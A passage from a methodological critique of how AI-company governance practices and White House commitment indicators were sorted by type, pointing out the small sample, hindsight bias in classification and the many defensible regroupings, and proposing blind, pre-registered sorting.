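The comparison also covers only six practices, three of them product practices. If type had no effect and the order of adoption were random, the product practices would still take the top three places 5 percent of the time, since they are one of 20 equally likely sets of three. Even a perfect ranking by type would therefore be weak evidence, and the actual ranking relies on different samples for different practices.

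The sorting is also open to hindsight bias because it was done with the scores already available, even though Scharpf's distinction is decades older than the AI evidence. System cards and pause commitments could each go in either group, so there are four possible versions of that comparison. Seven of the White House indicators are similarly doubtful, which allows 128 versions. A researcher who wanted a larger or smaller gap could find a defensible version that produced it.

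Reporting several versions, as in the White House comparison, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the same person chose which versions to try. In a stricter test, two people who had not seen the scores would sort the indicators separately and publish their lists before the next edition of the index.
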